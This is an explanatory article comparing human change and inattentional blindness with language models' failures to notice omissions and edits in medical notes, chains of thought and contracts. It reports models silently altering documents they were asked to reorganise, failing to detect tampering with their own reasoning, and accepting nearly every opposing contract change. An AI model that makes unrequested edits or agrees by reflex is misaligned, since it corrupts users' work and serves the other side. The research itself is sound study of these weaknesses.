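The project website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks only the 14 models from the 2025 paper, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple diff program solves the whole benchmark in time proportional to the length of the text, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can match such a program on short texts. A reviewer that can run code should use a diff program to find the differences and read only those.

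### Where a comparison falls short

The check that protected Linux depended on a master copy that the intruder had not touched. In the same thread, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o described a subtler attack. Someone could send a patch that claims to fix a bug but opens a security hole, forge the email so that it seems to come from a trusted developer, and hide the harmful change among plausible ones. If the maintainers accepted the patch, the master copy and the duplicate would both contain it, and the nightly comparison would find no difference. The manufacturer has the same problem if someone has already edited its only copy of the supply agreement.

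A comparison also covers only the text that goes into it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) shows that the text a program extracts from an office file can differ from what a person sees when opening it.

A diff program is also of little use after an extensive rewrite. If someone redrafts the whole supply agreement in plainer English, almost every line changes, and the list of differences is as long as the agreement. A reviewer then has to check whether each provision of the old text is still somewhere in the new one, even if the wording has changed.

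Medical notes pose a similar problem. AI systems called scribes now turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and a second model, the judge, compares each note with the transcript. A diff program doesn't help because the two texts share few sentences. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, which would happen half the time by chance.

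Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 79 and 94 percent for added or altered facts and between 50 and 63 percent for omissions. Rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several answers and optimising the prompt automatically changed how often judges raised flags, but the judges still could not reliably tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

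Fox and colleagues explain missed omissions much as Fu and colleagues do, saying that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. They therefore had the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. With a separate check for each fact, the system caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of the sound ones. When the whole procedure was done in a single request, it caught 36.9 percent and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent.

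These results support the idea that models need something definite to look for, but the better method still missed more than 60 percent of the omissions. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For instance, a deleted examination finding may still be mentioned in passing in the diagnosis, so a search for it succeeds even though the note no longer records it properly. The same could happen in a contract that still refers to a liability cap after the clause that sets it has been deleted.

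Raw detection rates can make newer models look better at finding omissions than they are. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong entries and others with entries missing. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, compared with only about 1.5 times as often for a frontier model. But the frontier model also proposed additions much more often. On one type of list, it detected 63.6 percent of omissions but also proposed additions to 54.4 percent of the complete lists. Once these false alarms are subtracted, the results do not establish that the model detected omissions at all. A buyer comparing model reviewers therefore also needs their results on unaltered documents.

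### Edits that nobody asked for

People increasingly ask models to reorganise or update their documents, and a model may silently change something else in the process, even with no adversary involved. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 to measure how often this happens. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and computer code, with six real documents of each kind. Most of the documents are between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long.

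In such a test, it is hard to know what a correct edit would look like. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using edits that can be undone. In one case, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them into one ledger ordered by date. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. The full test has ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, each starting from the result of the last.

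For every kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the contents and compares them with the original's. An unchanged document scores 100. For a recipe, the program checks the ingredients, steps and tips. Writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it sharply.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
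|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content by the end, and the full set of 19 models lost about half. Python code was the only kind of document that most models kept at least 98 percent intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level for 11 of the 52 kinds of document.

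These edits restructure whole documents, so someone who asks for one corrected paragraph should expect much less damage. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and progress was fast, with only 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But longer documents fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens, less than half the length of the supply agreement.

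Most round trips left the document almost intact, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once, and these large failures accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. At least one occurred in 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55 percent of GPT-5.4's. Someone who checked the first few edits and found them clean could easily conclude that the model was safe to leave unsupervised.

Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which should have let them change one passage without retyping the rest. The models' final scores were 6 points lower on average than without tools. They often wrote out the files themselves instead of using code, and they had more text to keep track of. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed system might do better.

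The person who delegates an edit usually still has the original, so for a small edit a diff program will show anything else the model changed. But after a reorganisation like the split ledger, it would list nearly everything. Another model can't be relied on to make the comparison instead. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge how similar the documents were, its ratings accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from their own programs.

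A check designed for the type of document works better. For the ledger, a short program could confirm that the separate files together contain as many entries as the original. That would catch deletions, the main fault of the weaker models. The strongest models mostly kept the entries but corrupted their contents, so the program would also have to compare every date, amount and description.

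## Change blindness in people and similar failures in models

People also miss differences between two versions of something, even when they see both within a second of each other. Psychologists call this change blindness. They distinguish it from inattentional blindness, in which a person busy with one task misses something else in plain view.

A reviewer given both the original and edited versions of a supply agreement could miss the edit, which would resemble change blindness. A reviewer given only the edited version and a question about delivery dates could miss a contradiction about the liability cap, which would resemble inattentional blindness.

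### Missing a difference between two views

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people a photograph of a real scene that alternated with an altered copy, with a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds between pictures. In each of the 48 copies, one object had disappeared, moved or changed colour. The participants knew which kinds of change to expect. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then had to describe it, so a lucky guess did not count.

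Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Participants needed an average of 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, to find a change in something none of the five had mentioned, and more than 80 alternations in some pictures. The average was 7.3 alternations when at least three of the five had mentioned the object. When the researchers removed the blank screens, the average was 1.4 alternations.

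A sudden change normally produces a motion signal that draws attention to it. The blank screens made the whole picture flicker, which masked this signal, so people had to search the scene part by part. They found the change much faster when a word shown before the pictures named the changed part, so the changes were easy to see for anyone who knew where to look. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people keep only the parts of a view that they attend to, and that the next view overwrites the rest.

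Simons and Levin tested change blindness on a university campus in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998). An experimenter with a map asked a pedestrian for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. The two experimenters wore different clothes and had clearly different voices, but only seven of the 15 pedestrians noticed the swap.

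All seven pedestrians who noticed the change were students of about the experimenters' age, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that the older pedestrians had classed the man as a student and noticed little else about him. To test this, they had the experimenters dress as construction workers and approach 12 students, four of whom noticed the change. One student who didn't notice said she had simply seen a construction worker.

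The pedestrians were talking to the person who was replaced, so attention alone did not guarantee that they would notice the change. Simons and Ambinder (2005) list among the main findings of the research that people may need to attend to an object to detect a change in it, but often miss the change even when they do. Simons and Levin suggest that people must also take in the features that differ. Someone who reads clause 14, thinks "liability cap" and moves on has attended to the clause without retaining the amount.

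### Missing something in plain view

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) had 192 people watch a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking through the players. Overall, 46 percent of the viewers missed her.

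Viewers missed the event more often when their task was harder. Of those who kept a single count, 64 percent noticed it, compared with 45 percent of those who counted bounced and thrown passes separately. Viewers also noticed the gorilla more often when it resembled the players they were following. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of the viewers who followed the black team saw it, compared with 27 percent of those who followed the white team.

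The experimenters asked viewers four increasingly direct questions, in case some had noticed the gorilla but thought it not worth mentioning. The last question was whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who had not reported the event at the first question reported it at a later one.

Experts miss such things in their own field. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and placed a picture of a gorilla in some of the images. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a later paper on expertise, reports that 20 of the radiologists missed it, as did all of the novices. Skilled basketball players also notice the gorilla in the video more often than beginners, so expertise seems to have helped in both cases.

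Readers of text have the same problem. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report had a stray sentence in a passage about bones. For 46 of the physicians, it was a normal result from an eye examination ("The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light"), and only ten of them marked it. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 marked it.

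The true rates may be somewhat higher, because some physicians may have noticed the sentence without writing anything down, and nobody asked them about it directly. The rates for the two sentences still differ greatly, and an adversarial edit would resemble the eye examination sentence much more than the television one.

### Models leave out what the task does not ask for

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on models. The study used 64 invented radiology cases, presented as text. Each described a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Models received each case with three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report the nodule and mention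 nothing else.

Let R be 1 if the model's answer mentions the life-threatening finding and 0 if it does not. The inattentional gap for one case is

gap = R(open) − R(narrow),

and the gap for a model is the average over the cases where R(open) is 1. This restriction matters because it removes the cases that the model could not handle at all. In every case that counts, the same model has reported the same finding from the same text when asked openly.

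The image-based study followed the gorilla experiments more closely. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images, making 48 pictures from 12 originals. The models were asked either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected. The table shows how often each model mentioned the life-threatening finding or the star when asked to count ribs.

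| Model | Finding in text, during a nodule work-up | Star in image, while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

With the open instructions, all four models reported the finding in about 100 percent of the texts and the star in 79 to 96 percent of the images. GPT-4o's gap on the texts was therefore about 0.92. Given the open request for images, GPT-4o also falsely described an artificial object in 36 percent of the images that had none, whereas no model did so while counting ribs.

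When told to report only the nodule, every model left out the life-threatening finding in every case. This is weak evidence of blindness, because the instruction prohibited reporting anything else. The request for a detailed work-up has no such restriction, and a doctor who received it would surely still mention a collapsing lung.

One might object that the models were just following instructions here too. Shin replies that the viewers of the basketball video also missed the gorilla because they were following an instruction to count passes. This is a good answer about the effect, since someone who relies on the report loses the same information either way. But the viewers could not report the gorilla even when an experimenter asked about it by name, while a model can go back to the text and answer.

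The scoring may have exaggerated the gap a little. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the answers, and they read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the work-up requests three weeks later and had the judges read the answers in full, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19 to 20 percent of cases, up from 8 to 9 percent. Those two models completed the work-up about nine times in ten in the repeat, so an evaluation that scored only the nodule work-up would have rated them highly.

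Shin also ran 24 of the cases on three stronger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the finding under either narrow instruction, although it produced only nine usable pairs of answers for the work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, and in 96 percent even when the instruction forbade mentioning other findings and said that doing so would count as a failure. Shin suggests that the companies may have differed in how much weight they gave in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers. If so, a buyer can't infer from a model's capability whether it will mention such a finding.

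Answer length also mattered. When Shin asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the other finding. With three questions, the answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the other finding in 88 percent of cases, up from zero. The OpenAI models did not improve. For some models, then, asking for a brief answer may itself cause omissions.

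Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and GPT-4o mini's reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding that a report had left out. Claude flagged all 24 critical findings, none of which GPT-4o mini had mentioned. It also raised false alarms in three of 24 cases that had no critical finding.

This test was easy for a second reader because the text stated each finding outright, and medical knowledge is enough to recognise it as an emergency. A $500,000 liability cap is not obviously a problem, so a reviewer could miss it in a second open review of the supply agreement as easily as in the first.

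### Altered reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They took chains of thought on difficult science, humanities and mathematics questions, altered half of them, and gave each one back to the model as its own reasoning.

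The drastic changes included deleting the second half of the reasoning, replacing all of it with another model's work on the same problem, and inserting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. The researchers then asked the model whether anyone had modified the text, so guessing would be right half the time. Even when the models were warned that someone might have altered the text, most results were only modestly above 50 percent, and many were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance and did not comment on the missing halves or the replaced reasoning.

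In another test, the researchers altered a single step, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the models' success rates for finding the rainforest sentence ranged from 42.5 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5 percent (Qwen3-235B). They found a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time.

The rainforest sentence was easy to find because it had nothing to do with the problem. When Napa and colleagues inserted sentences that were relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy at saying whether the text had been modified fell well below chance. Similarly, the physicians in the radiology study marked the television line far more often than the medical sentence.

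Some of these misses are excusable. A reworded step kept its meaning, so the only clue was a slight difference in style. The models also had no original to compare it with. A model has no memory of text it wrote in an earlier session, so it has to read its own reasoning as it would read another model's. Consistent with this, the four models were about equally good at detecting changes to their own reasoning and to other models' reasoning.

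Failing to notice the missing halves is harder to excuse, because reasoning that stops partway usually leaves a visible gap. Models can sometimes use such a gap to find a deletion. Kimi K2.5 located one deleted step because the text discussed the answer options in order and jumped from G to I.

### Swapped words and surprisal

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered text while models were still writing it. The models answered simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. With 100 questions and 101 replacement words, each model went through 10,100 trials.

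Cetoli measured the effect on the model's predictions as well as its replies. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one. The surprisal of a token is

s = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave the token in view of all the text before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap, leaving out the swapped word itself, and compared this with the average for the model's undisturbed answer to the same question.

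Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. Because it is a logarithm, a rise of 0.06 means that the model's tokens were typically about 6 percent less probable than usual, and a rise of 0.54 means that they were about 42 percent less probable. The models' comments on the odd word did not follow the same pattern, as these five show:

| Model | Rise in surprisal | Replies that remark on the odd word |
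|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% |

Between 1 and 46 percent of replies, depending on the model, contained an explicit remark. Far more, between 62 and 97 percent, became incoherent or repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than one in a thousand replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Models that commented usually attributed the word to an innocent cause, such as a typing error or a mistake in the user's question. After "rowboat" appeared in its answer, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and explained what it had meant to say.

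The test made it difficult for a model to explain the problem, because the program kept replacing "the" throughout the reply and so corrupted the explanation too. Nobody had asked the models to look for anything odd, either.

Neither this test nor the one on altered reasoning included frontier models. Cetoli used open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, because they had to fit on a single graphics card. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because the companies' interfaces do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. They caution that newer models might do much better.

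### Registering an anomaly and reporting it

Cetoli's results suggest that an anomaly can affect a model's processing without the model reporting it. Something similar happens in people. Shin notes that many of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who say they noticed nothing unusual can still do better than chance when they have to choose an answer about the unexpected object's colour or location. The experiments also found that people are generally biased towards saying they noticed nothing.

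If a reviewer detects a contradiction but leaves it out of its report, a different instruction may be enough to make it report the contradiction. If the contradiction has no effect on the reviewer's processing, the user needs a better model, or the original document to compare with the edited one.

A rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model has registered an error as an error, because even a simple program that counts which words follow which would predict less well after a nonsense word. In Shin's experiment, the open instruction shows that a model can report the finding, but in a separate session from the nodule work-up. During the work-up, the model may have recognised the emergency and left it out, or it may never have processed it as an emergency. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity to find out, as Kurfalı proposed for conflicting passages.

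Reviewers could also use surprisal. A program could run a contract through an open model and list the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability. It would easily find "scarf" in place of "the", but the lowered cap might not stand out. The program is more likely to flag the insurance schedule. After processing the altered clause 14, the model would assign a higher probability to seeing $500,000 again on page 52, so the old figure of $5,000,000 might have a high surprisal. None of these studies tried this on documents. A long contract contains many other improbable words, so false alarms could be a serious problem.

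### What the comparison predicts for reviewers

Change blindness in people is a poor guide to models that have both versions of a document. A person loses most of the first view when the second appears, while a model keeps both texts in its context window and can attend to any part of either. Models can still miss deletions, but the cause must be different, and the failure is less persistent than the human one, since Claude 4 Sonnet scored almost perfectly on the poems and number sequences in AbsenceBench. The comparison doesn't apply if the reviewer has only the edited version, because there is no earlier view to lose.

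Inattentional blindness is a better guide, because in both people and models a narrow task reduces what gets reported. If the manufacturer asks a model for a detailed analysis of the delivery terms, it should not take silence about the liability cap as a sign that the cap is fine. A separate open review would cover more, and it is cheap. A person who has counted passes cannot watch the video again with fresh eyes after learning about the gorilla, but a model can start a new session with no memory of the first. (Experiments on scientific papers have measured how an instruction to check for errors changes a model's review, and how often human referees find planted errors.)

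In both the human and model results, insertions are also harder to notice when they fit their surroundings. Detection rates for absurd insertions are therefore weak evidence of how a reviewer would handle a careful adversary.

These model studies did not test other predictions from the human experiments. Rensink and colleagues' results suggest that an adversary would fool human readers more often by editing something peripheral, such as a schedule at the back of the contract. That advantage may be smaller against a model, which processes every token of the schedule, but a model could still judge the schedule unimportant and leave it out of its report. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the medical research, notes that a radiologist who has found one abnormality can become less likely to notice others. A model that finds one obvious mistake in a contract might also report it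 and stop. Shin's results on short answers make this plausible, so it is sensible to ask a reviewer for a complete list of problems.

Human inattentional blindness seems to come from a limited capacity for attention, which instructions cannot remove. The comparison with models is misleading if it suggests that they have a similar fixed limit. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received the same cases and instructions, and one never mentioned the dangerous finding while the other almost always did. The percentages for people and models are also not comparable, because the tasks have little in common. GPT-4o missed 92 percent of the findings and viewers missed 46 percent of the walkers, but this does not mean that GPT-4o is twice as blind as a person.

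Models also report things that aren't there, an error the gorilla experiments do not cover. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on pictures with an essential part of an object removed. No model noticed the absence more than 75 percent of the time, and four noticed it less than half the time. The models could identify the parts in the original pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98.3 percent of the time. Tools for cropping the picture or adjusting its contrast did not solve the problem.

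A model reviewing a contract could make the same mistake. If someone has deleted clause 14, which limited the supplier's liability, and the manufacturer asks whether the agreement contains such a limit, the model might say yes because such agreements usually do. The manufacturer can guard against this by asking the model to quote the clause and then searching the agreement for the quoted words.

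## Contract review: planted drafting errors and altered clauses

Before the parties sign a contract, a lawyer usually reads it one last time to look for drafting mistakes, a job known as scrubbing. The parties have already agreed on the terms, so the lawyer mainly checks that the document expresses them consistently. Thomson Reuters' *Use Deal Proof*, a guide to a program that does part of this work, lists typical checks: that every special term has exactly one definition, that the numbering and dates are correct, and that cross-references lead to real clauses.

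Capitalisation can change what the parties to a contract owe each other. Contracts give some words a special meaning and mark them with a capital letter. Suppose a supply agreement defines "Modifications" as changes the manufacturer makes to a pump's motor, and the warranty excludes pumps with Modifications. If the exclusion has a small "m", the supplier could argue that repainting a pump cancels the warranty. Thomson Reuters' *Top 10 Drafting Pitfalls* warns that an opponent can use an uncapitalised term in this way to widen an exclusion.

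Cross-references can matter even more. Suppose the liability cap in clause 14 applies "except to claims under clause 11", which covers injuries to people, while clause 12 covers late delivery. Changing 11 to 12 caps the supplier's liability for injuries and removes the cap for late delivery. The new reference still points to an existing clause, so the error isn't obvious.

A missing clause can be just as expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites the American case *Perini v. Greate Bay*, in which a contract did not waive consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract fee.

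### ContractScrub: the last read before signing

The contracts in *ContractScrub* come from *CUAD* (2021), a collection of 510 commercial contracts that range from a few pages to more than 100. According to *Thomson*, nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice prepared 44 of them for the benchmark. They recorded the existing errors and inserted more so that the rarer kinds would appear often enough.

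The answer key has 3,014 items in nine categories. One category asks the model to list the contract's defined terms, and the other eight are types of error. The examples in this table are invented:

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms to list | 1,505 | "Products" means the pumps in Schedule A |
| Capitalised terms without a definition | 689 | A clause requires "Acceptance Tests" that no clause defines |
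| Defined terms without a capital | 317 | "the products" instead of "the Products" |
| Incorrect party references | 130 | The buyer, not the supplier, must repair faulty pumps |
| Five other error types, including wrong cross-references | 373 | The exception to the cap refers to clause 12 instead of clause 11 |

The model receives a whole contract and one category at a time, and has to return each item with its location. Repeated errors count separately, so a model that reports an uncapitalised term once when it occurs five times has found one item out of five. If R₁ to R₉ are the recall figures for the nine categories, the main score is

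average recall = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₉) / 9.

Each category counts equally, however many items it has. Without this rule, listing defined terms would make up half of the score.

In the August 2026 version, only one frontier model reached an average recall of 0.75, so all the others missed more than a quarter of the items in an average category. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, only one model exceeded 0.60. Both statements could describe the same results if one model was far ahead of the rest. The difference could also come from newer models or a revised answer key, but neither abstract explains it.

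Recall on actual errors may be lower than these averages, because they include listing defined terms, which is probably the easiest category. If a model with an average of 0.75 had a recall of 0.95 on that category, its average for the eight error types would be (9 × 0.75 − 0.95) / 8, or about 0.73.

Thomson Reuters, whose researchers worked on the benchmark, also tested its own legal model, Thomson-1.0-Large. It scored 56.3 percent. Its average over six tests of contract understanding, including this one, was 71 percent, and most of the other tests show the model a short passage and ask a question about it. Part of the difference may come from having to search a whole contract, but the tasks also differ in other ways. (Experiments on financial reports measure the effect of length more directly.)

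Having the model review each contract three times and then combine its answers into one raised its score only slightly, to 58.7 percent. If each review had missed errors independently, the three together would have found about 92 percent of them (1 − 0.437³ ≈ 0.92). Either the reviews mostly missed the same errors, or the model dropped correct findings when it combined them. *Thomson* found on other tasks that its model was poor at turning several good answers into one better answer, which supports the second explanation. Keeping every finding from all three reviews would avoid that problem but produce more false alarms.

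Older proofreading software can handle part of this test. Thomson Reuters' *Understand Flags* describes a program that flags terms with no definition, terms with two definitions and terms that the contract defines but never uses. Simple rules are enough for these checks. But if the exception to the cap refers to clause 12 when it should refer to clause 11, such rules can't catch the error, because clause 12 exists and finding the mistake requires understanding what the exception is for. It makes sense to run the program first and use a model for the errors that depend on meaning.

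ContractScrub is a directed check, so its scores probably overestimate what the same models would find in an open review. The scores also provide little evidence about whether models notice edits that leave the drafting tidy. For example, an edit that lowers a cap in the contract but keeps the capitalization and cross-references correct doesn't belong to any of the categories in the table.

### CLAUSE: alterations that change an obligation

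*Better Call CLAUSE* covers substantive changes. It uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce more than 7,500 altered contracts containing about 24,000 changes in total. The originals came from CUAD and from ContractNLI, a collection of about 600 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements.

The alterations are ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws such as broken references, and direct inconsistencies. Each of these five kinds has one version that contradicts another part of the contract and one that contradicts American law, which makes ten categories.

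One example the researchers gave Gemini concerns a supplier's duty to deliver goods that meet the specifications in a schedule. In the original, any failure to meet them is a material breach, and the buyer can demand a refund or replacements within 30 days. In the altered version, the supplier "shall make every effort to deliver goods in accordance with the specifications", and if it fails, the two sides discuss what to do. A supplier that tried and failed has arguably not broken the contract, and the buyer has lost its right to a refund. The new wording would look ordinary to anyone who hadn't seen the original.

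The researchers told Gemini to act as a contract analyst or compliance officer, make several alterations to each contract, and record where each one was and what it contradicted. For a legal contradiction, it also had to name the law and link to an official copy. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each alteration with the relevant law or clauses, and the researchers kept only those it judged strong contradictions. Three experts in language technology checked a sample and accepted 98.6 percent of it. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic.

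This filter makes the benchmark cleaner but less like a real attack. It keeps the alterations that a model recognises as contradictions when told where to look. An adversary with the same tools would instead use the ones the filter rejected.

In the simplest task, models answered yes or no to whether a document contained any discrepancies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 95.8 percent on CUAD contracts with omissions that created a contradiction within the text. That looks excellent, but its accuracy was only 49.8 percent, about as good as tossing a coin. The published figures are enough to work out why. Let p be the share of documents with an alteration, R the recall, and F the share of unaltered documents for which the model said yes. Then

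accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − F)

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

Solving these for p and F shows that about half the documents were unaltered, and that the models said yes to most of those too:

| Model | Said yes to altered contracts | Said yes to unaltered contracts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 81% |

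Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes to nearly everything, so its high recall is not evidence that it detected the omissions. Poor reading cannot easily explain the last two rows, because a model that could not detect alterations at all should answer yes equally often in both columns. These results suggest a problem in how the test was set up. The paper also doesn't make clear whether a model was given the original and altered versions together or one at a time.

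Some of the "yes" answers for unaltered contracts may have been correct. Lawyers working on ContractScrub found errors already in CUAD contracts, which come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Stevenson (2026) says in *Introducing Proofread* that more than 60 percent of such filed contracts have drafting errors, though his company sells proofreading software, so the figure may be too high. Still, if most contracts contain errors, asking whether a contract contains any error is a poor test.

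A harder task in *Better Call CLAUSE* required models to quote each faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it, once with instructions alone and once with a worked example added. With the example, models missed fewer alterations but also flagged more unaltered passages. The effect was strongest for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An example may therefore make a model more likely to report problems without making it better at distinguishing real problems from false ones.

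Other models judged the explanations clear but incomplete, giving them about 4 for clarity and about 2 for completeness on a scale of 0 to 5. When an alteration broke a law, even the best of the four models tested named the right law less than 14 percent of the time. All four were small or old by late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### When the changes are already visible

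Lawyers negotiate contracts by redlining, which means sending a draft back and forth with their changes marked. RedlineBench tests models on this task. Crosby, a law firm, and micro1, which supplies AI training data, made the benchmark, so both stand to gain if models turn out to need more training by lawyers.

The benchmark simulates three negotiations between AgentCo, a young software company, and much larger customers. Each negotiation has four turns. In the first turn, the model receives a clean draft and decides what to change. In later turns, it receives a draft with the other side's changes marked, and can accept, reject or amend them. It also has a description of the deal and its own side's instructions.

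Practising lawyers did the same turns and wrote pass-or-fail criteria based on the decisions they considered most important. Three models judged each answer by majority vote. The table shows the share of criteria that the tested models met, weighted by importance.

| Model | Turn 1 (clean draft) | Turn 2 (marked changes) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.3% | 55.3% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.6% | 54.8% | 47.3% |
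| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 50.7% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% |

All four models did worst on the clean draft, where nothing directed them to a particular clause. The lawyers agreed most about what mattered on this turn, so the low scores are unlikely to reflect only differences of opinion.

When changes were marked, the models mainly erred by accepting too many of them. They met 80 to 99 percent of the criteria that called for accepting a change, but only 6 to 50 percent of those that called for rejecting one. In one turn, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98 and 6.6 percent, close to the 100 and 0 percent a model would get by accepting everything. The instructions for that negotiation encouraged concessions by describing the deal as one AgentCo had to win, but the models also accepted too much in the two negotiations without such an instruction.

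The document already showed the models every change, so these were not failures to notice. micro1 concludes that the models don't really understand what is commercially at stake. They might also understand the effect of a change but accept it anyway because training has made them tend to agree. Asking each model to state who gains from a change, and by how much, before it decides would help to separate these explanations. A model that described the effect correctly but still accepted the change would need different instructions more than legal knowledge.

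Evidence from Japan suggests that poor understanding is at least part of the problem. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) took 322 sound clauses and planted a one-sided term in each, such as unlimited liability for one party, to make training data. Training a model to spot these terms did not help it with checklists based on official commentary, which ask what a clause would mean for a start-up that later wants to sell itself or list its shares. Claude Opus covered slightly less than half of the checklist points, and the open models tested covered 17 to 27 percent.

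Even if a file comparison exposed the edit to the cap in the supply agreement, a model asked to decide on the $500,000 figure might well accept it. The terms are settled by the last read before signing, so the manufacturer can avoid relying on that judgement by asking for a list of every change since the agreed draft and treating each one as unauthorised until somebody explains it.

The models' edits could make small changes harder to notice. The lawyers' edits in RedlineBench averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518, because the models more often replaced large parts of a paragraph. When a whole paragraph appears as new text, a reader can easily overlook a single word that changes an obligation.

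### Comparisons with lawyers

Lawyers also miss errors, so a recall of 0.75 could be better or worse than theirs. Two studies compared models with lawyers on the same contracts, though neither planted errors. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), models and lawyers reviewed ten real procurement contracts against a playbook, a list of standard points to check. Judged against senior lawyers' answers, GPT-4 was about as good as junior lawyers at finding issues, and both tended to report too few. The reviewers knew what to look for because they had the playbook, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

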